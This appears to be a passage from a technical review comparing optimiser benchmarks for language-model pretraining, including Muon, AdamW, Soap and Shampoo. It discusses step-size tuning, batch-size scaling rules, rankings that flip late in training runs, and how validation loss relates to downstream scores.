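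Wen and colleagues extrapolated further, to a model with 7 billion weights at the Chinchilla ratio, and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW. Their formulas give a loss of 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW. The typical errors of the two fits are 0.005 and 0.003, so either optimiser could be ahead.

### Rankings that flip before the end of a run

Comparing optimisers partway through a long run saves computation, but it can give the wrong winner because most schedules lower the step size towards the end. The weights then fluctuate less, and the loss falls by different amounts for different optimisers.

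In an invented example, optimiser A has a loss of 3.10 after 80 per cent of the run and optimiser B has a loss of 3.12. By the end, A's loss has fallen to 3.03 and B's to 3.01. B is better for the full run, although A was ahead for most of it.

Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times as the step size decayed. They also found that changing only the weight decay could make the loss fall faster at first but level off too early. They recommend comparing only finished runs, each with a schedule that matches its length. They question one of the comparisons that the developers of the Kimi models used to claim that Muon is twice as fast as AdamW, because the step size in that comparison had not fully decayed. They also consider the developers' AdamW step sizes of 0.0008 to 0.0009 too low.

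### Carrying a step size to a longer run

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) used a simpler procedure. They tuned each optimiser on runs close to the Chinchilla ratio and generally kept the same settings for longer runs. For example, they tuned 124-million-parameter models on 2.1 billion tokens and trained them on up to 16.8 billion. They trained about 2,900 models, which took roughly 30,000 GPU-hours.

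The results that Wen and colleagues published for Muon show what this shortcut can cost:

| Model and run length | Muon, step size 0.004 | Muon, step size 0.008 | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion weights, 1× Chinchilla | 2.891 | **2.886** | 2.905 |
| 1.2 billion, 2× | **2.827** | 2.833 | 2.836 |
| 1.2 billion, 4× | **2.780** | 2.793 | 2.787 |
| 130 million, 16× | **3.192** | 3.202 | 3.207 |

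Bold marks the better step size for Muon. A researcher who tuned Muon on the shortest run would choose 0.008, but at four times that length Muon loses to AdamW with 0.008 and beats it with 0.004. On the smallest model at 16×, Muon beats NAdamW, which reached 3.200, only with the smaller step size. The paper's text still ranks NAdamW ahead of Muon there.

Semenov and colleagues found that other settings can also need retuning. When they retuned the 124-million-weight models for 16.8 billion tokens, AdamW did better with a β₂ of 0.999 than with the common 0.95. They also raised the constant for AdEMAMix's slow average from 0.999 to 0.9999.

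The batch sizes were very different, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that AdamW's β₂ carries over. A running average with constant β covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps. With batches of 131,000 tokens, a β₂ of 0.95 covers about 2.6 million tokens and 0.999 covers about 131 million. Wen and colleagues used a β₂ of 0.98 with batches of about a million tokens, which covers about 52 million. As a ratio, that is much closer to the window for 0.999 than to the one for 0.95, which may be why they did not need to change β₂.

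### Why the two benchmarks rank Muon differently

In the largest standard models that Semenov and colleagues tested, with 720 million weights, AdEMAMix and Mars did best, ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues ranked Muon well ahead of Mars but did not test AdEMAMix, so the direct disagreement is over Muon and Mars.

| | Wen and colleagues | Semenov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size in the most thoroughly tuned small runs | At least 400,000 tokens | 16,000 and 131,000 tokens |
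| Typical step sizes for models above 500 million weights | 0.004 to 0.008 | 0.001 to 0.002 |
| Separate step size for Muon's matrices | Tuned | Tuned for basic Muon, not listed for D-Muon |
| Length of each training sequence | 4,096 tokens | 512 tokens |

Wen and colleagues think batch size explains most of the difference. Mars and AdEMAMix average out gradient noise, which should help most when batches are small. However, Mars's results do not fit this explanation. Semenov and colleagues found that Mars did poorly with the smallest batches, improved with larger ones, and came second with batches of 262,000 tokens. It was also one of the two best on the 720-million-weight models, where the batch was a million tokens, close to the sizes Wen and colleagues used.

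The step sizes are a more plausible cause for the larger models. Wen and colleagues point out that Semenov and colleagues reused some step sizes from smaller models without tuning them for every optimiser. If the best step size for Muon was 0.004 and the search stopped at 0.002, Muon would look worse than it is. But Mars might also have improved with a larger step size, so the effect on the ranking is uncertain. Retraining the 720-million-weight models with both optimisers at step sizes up to 0.008 would test this.

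The third proposed cause concerns the parts of the network that Muon does not train. Muon trains the internal weight matrices, while AdamW usually trains the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) and the output layer. The two optimisers need different step sizes, so one shared value would be wrong for at least one part. On the largest model, Wen and colleagues used 0.004 or 0.008 for the matrices and 0.0012 for the rest.

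This cause can apply only to some of the results, because Semenov and colleagues did tune a separate step size for basic Muon. They also tested D-Muon, which applies weight decay to all the weights and did much better than basic Muon at three model sizes. Wen and colleagues used weight decay with Muon too, so part of the disagreement may come from using the name "Muon" for two different algorithms.

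### Retuning at every batch size

Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, trained a small language model on about 1.7 billion tokens at batch sizes of 128,000, 512,000, 1 million and 2 million tokens. Since the amount of text was fixed, the number of steps fell from about 13,000 at the smallest batch size to about 800 at the largest. They tuned Adam, Lion, Muon, Soap and Shampoo separately at each batch size, again by coordinate descent.

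Soap was best at batch sizes up to a million tokens, leading by up to 0.012, but at 2 million it fell to third, 0.021 behind Shampoo. Muon and Shampoo also changed places, but that reversal is much less certain because Muon led by only 0.0035 at 512,000 tokens and trailed by 0.0037 at 2 million. When Dang and colleagues replaced weight decay with a method that keeps the size of each weight matrix constant, Soap again led at the smaller batches and Shampoo at the largest. Soap's lead at a million tokens was then only 0.0003, too small to mean anything without many seeds.

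Soap and Shampoo recalculated their matrices at every step. Dang and colleagues did not tune this frequency or how the matrices were initialised, so the result applies to these versions of the two optimisers.

This kind of reversal can happen without a tuning mistake. Dang and colleagues proved that on some simple quadratic losses, SGD beats Newton's method (which divides each step by the curvature) at a batch size of one but loses at a large batch size, even when both are perfectly tuned. Newton's method moves faster along flat directions but also amplifies the noise in those directions. Larger batches reduce that noise, so the benefit of moving faster outweighs the harm from the noise.

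### Why no simple rule replaces retuning

Researchers often avoid retuning by applying a scaling rule. If the batch grows by a factor of κ, one rule multiplies the step size by κ and another by √κ. Either can be correct, depending on the noise.

Take sign descent on a single weight without momentum. Each step has length α, and its average progress is α times the share of correct signs minus the share of wrong ones. Suppose the batch grows by a factor of 16. The noise falls to a quarter, but the same amount of text now gives only a sixteenth as many steps. To make the same total progress, the step size has to grow by a factor that depends on the original noise:

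| Noise relative to the slope | Average sign before | Average sign after | Required increase in step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 0.027 | 0.106 | 4.0 times |
| 3 times | 0.26 | 0.82 | 5.1 times |
| 0.3 times | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16 times |

With heavy noise, the larger batch makes each step about four times as effective, so the step size needs to grow only by √16. With little noise, nearly every sign was already correct at the smaller batch size, so the step size alone has to make up for taking fewer steps. The weights in a real network differ in how noisy their gradients are, so no single factor suits all of them.

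Dang and colleagues tested 216 scaling rules for Muon, combined with AdamW for the remaining weights. They tuned the settings at a batch of 128,000 tokens and used each rule to carry them to larger batches. These are four of the results:

| Rule | Loss at 512,000 tokens | Loss at 2 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every setting | 3.290 | 3.405 |
| Multiply both step sizes by √κ | 3.283 | 3.460 |
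| Multiply Muon's step size by κ and AdamW's by √κ, and shorten all running averages to cover the same amount of text | 3.310 | 3.722 |
| Multiply Muon's weight decay by κ and shorten only AdamW's average of squared gradients | 3.282 | 3.380 |

At 2 million tokens, both rules that raised the step sizes did worse than changing nothing. The last rule had the best average over all the batch sizes. For an image network, the best rule was a different one, which multiplied both step sizes by √κ and left weight decay unchanged. Momentum was the main setting that carried over between the two experiments, since the best rule in each kept Muon's momentum and AdamW's β₁ constant.

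The image results are medians over three seeds, while the language-model results give one loss per rule. Picking the best of 216 single runs favours lucky ones, so the exact winner is uncertain. The gap of more than 0.3 between the worst and best rules in the table is far too large to be due to luck.

Another experiment supports the idea that different directions need different factors. When Dang and colleagues switched a partly trained model to batches 16 times larger, with step sizes multiplied by four, its loss was higher than if it had continued at the small batch size. They then kept small-batch updates in only the 768 directions of greatest curvature, out of about 85 million. For switches during most of the run, this removed between 35 and 59.5 per cent of the extra loss over the next 1,024 small-batch steps, while keeping them in 768 random directions instead changed it by at most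 3 per cent. The benefit disappeared near the end of training, when the step size was already falling.

### What the loss on held-out text can miss

These benchmarks compare optimisers by their models' loss on text that was not used in training, so a model cannot score well just by memorising its training text. Wen and colleagues measured this loss on C4, a collection of web pages, but trained on other web pages, code and mathematics, so their score also reflects how well the models handle text from a different source. Training and validation losses followed about the same trend for every optimiser, so there was little sign that models trained with one optimiser memorised more than those trained with another.

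Using the same held-out text to choose the settings and report the result leaves selection bias in the result. In the AdamW search on the largest model, ten of the twenty settings had losses within 0.005 of the lowest. If those ten were equally good and the seed added noise of 0.003, the lowest loss would look about 0.005 better than it was. Muon had only two settings at that length, so the bias would favour AdamW, but it is much smaller than Muon's lead of 0.019.

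As in Raj and Deb's fine-tuning experiments, a lower loss may not mean better answers. Wen and colleagues tested the largest models on ten sets of questions after training at eight times the Chinchilla ratio:

| Optimiser | Validation loss | Average score on the questions |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.752 | 67.15% |
| NAdamW | 2.749 | 66.70% |
| Muon | 2.748 | 66.98% |

AdamW had the highest loss but also the highest average score. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. On the smaller models, lower loss went with better scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. At 1.2 billion weights, Wen and colleagues concluded that the remaining speed-up no longer improved performance on the questions.
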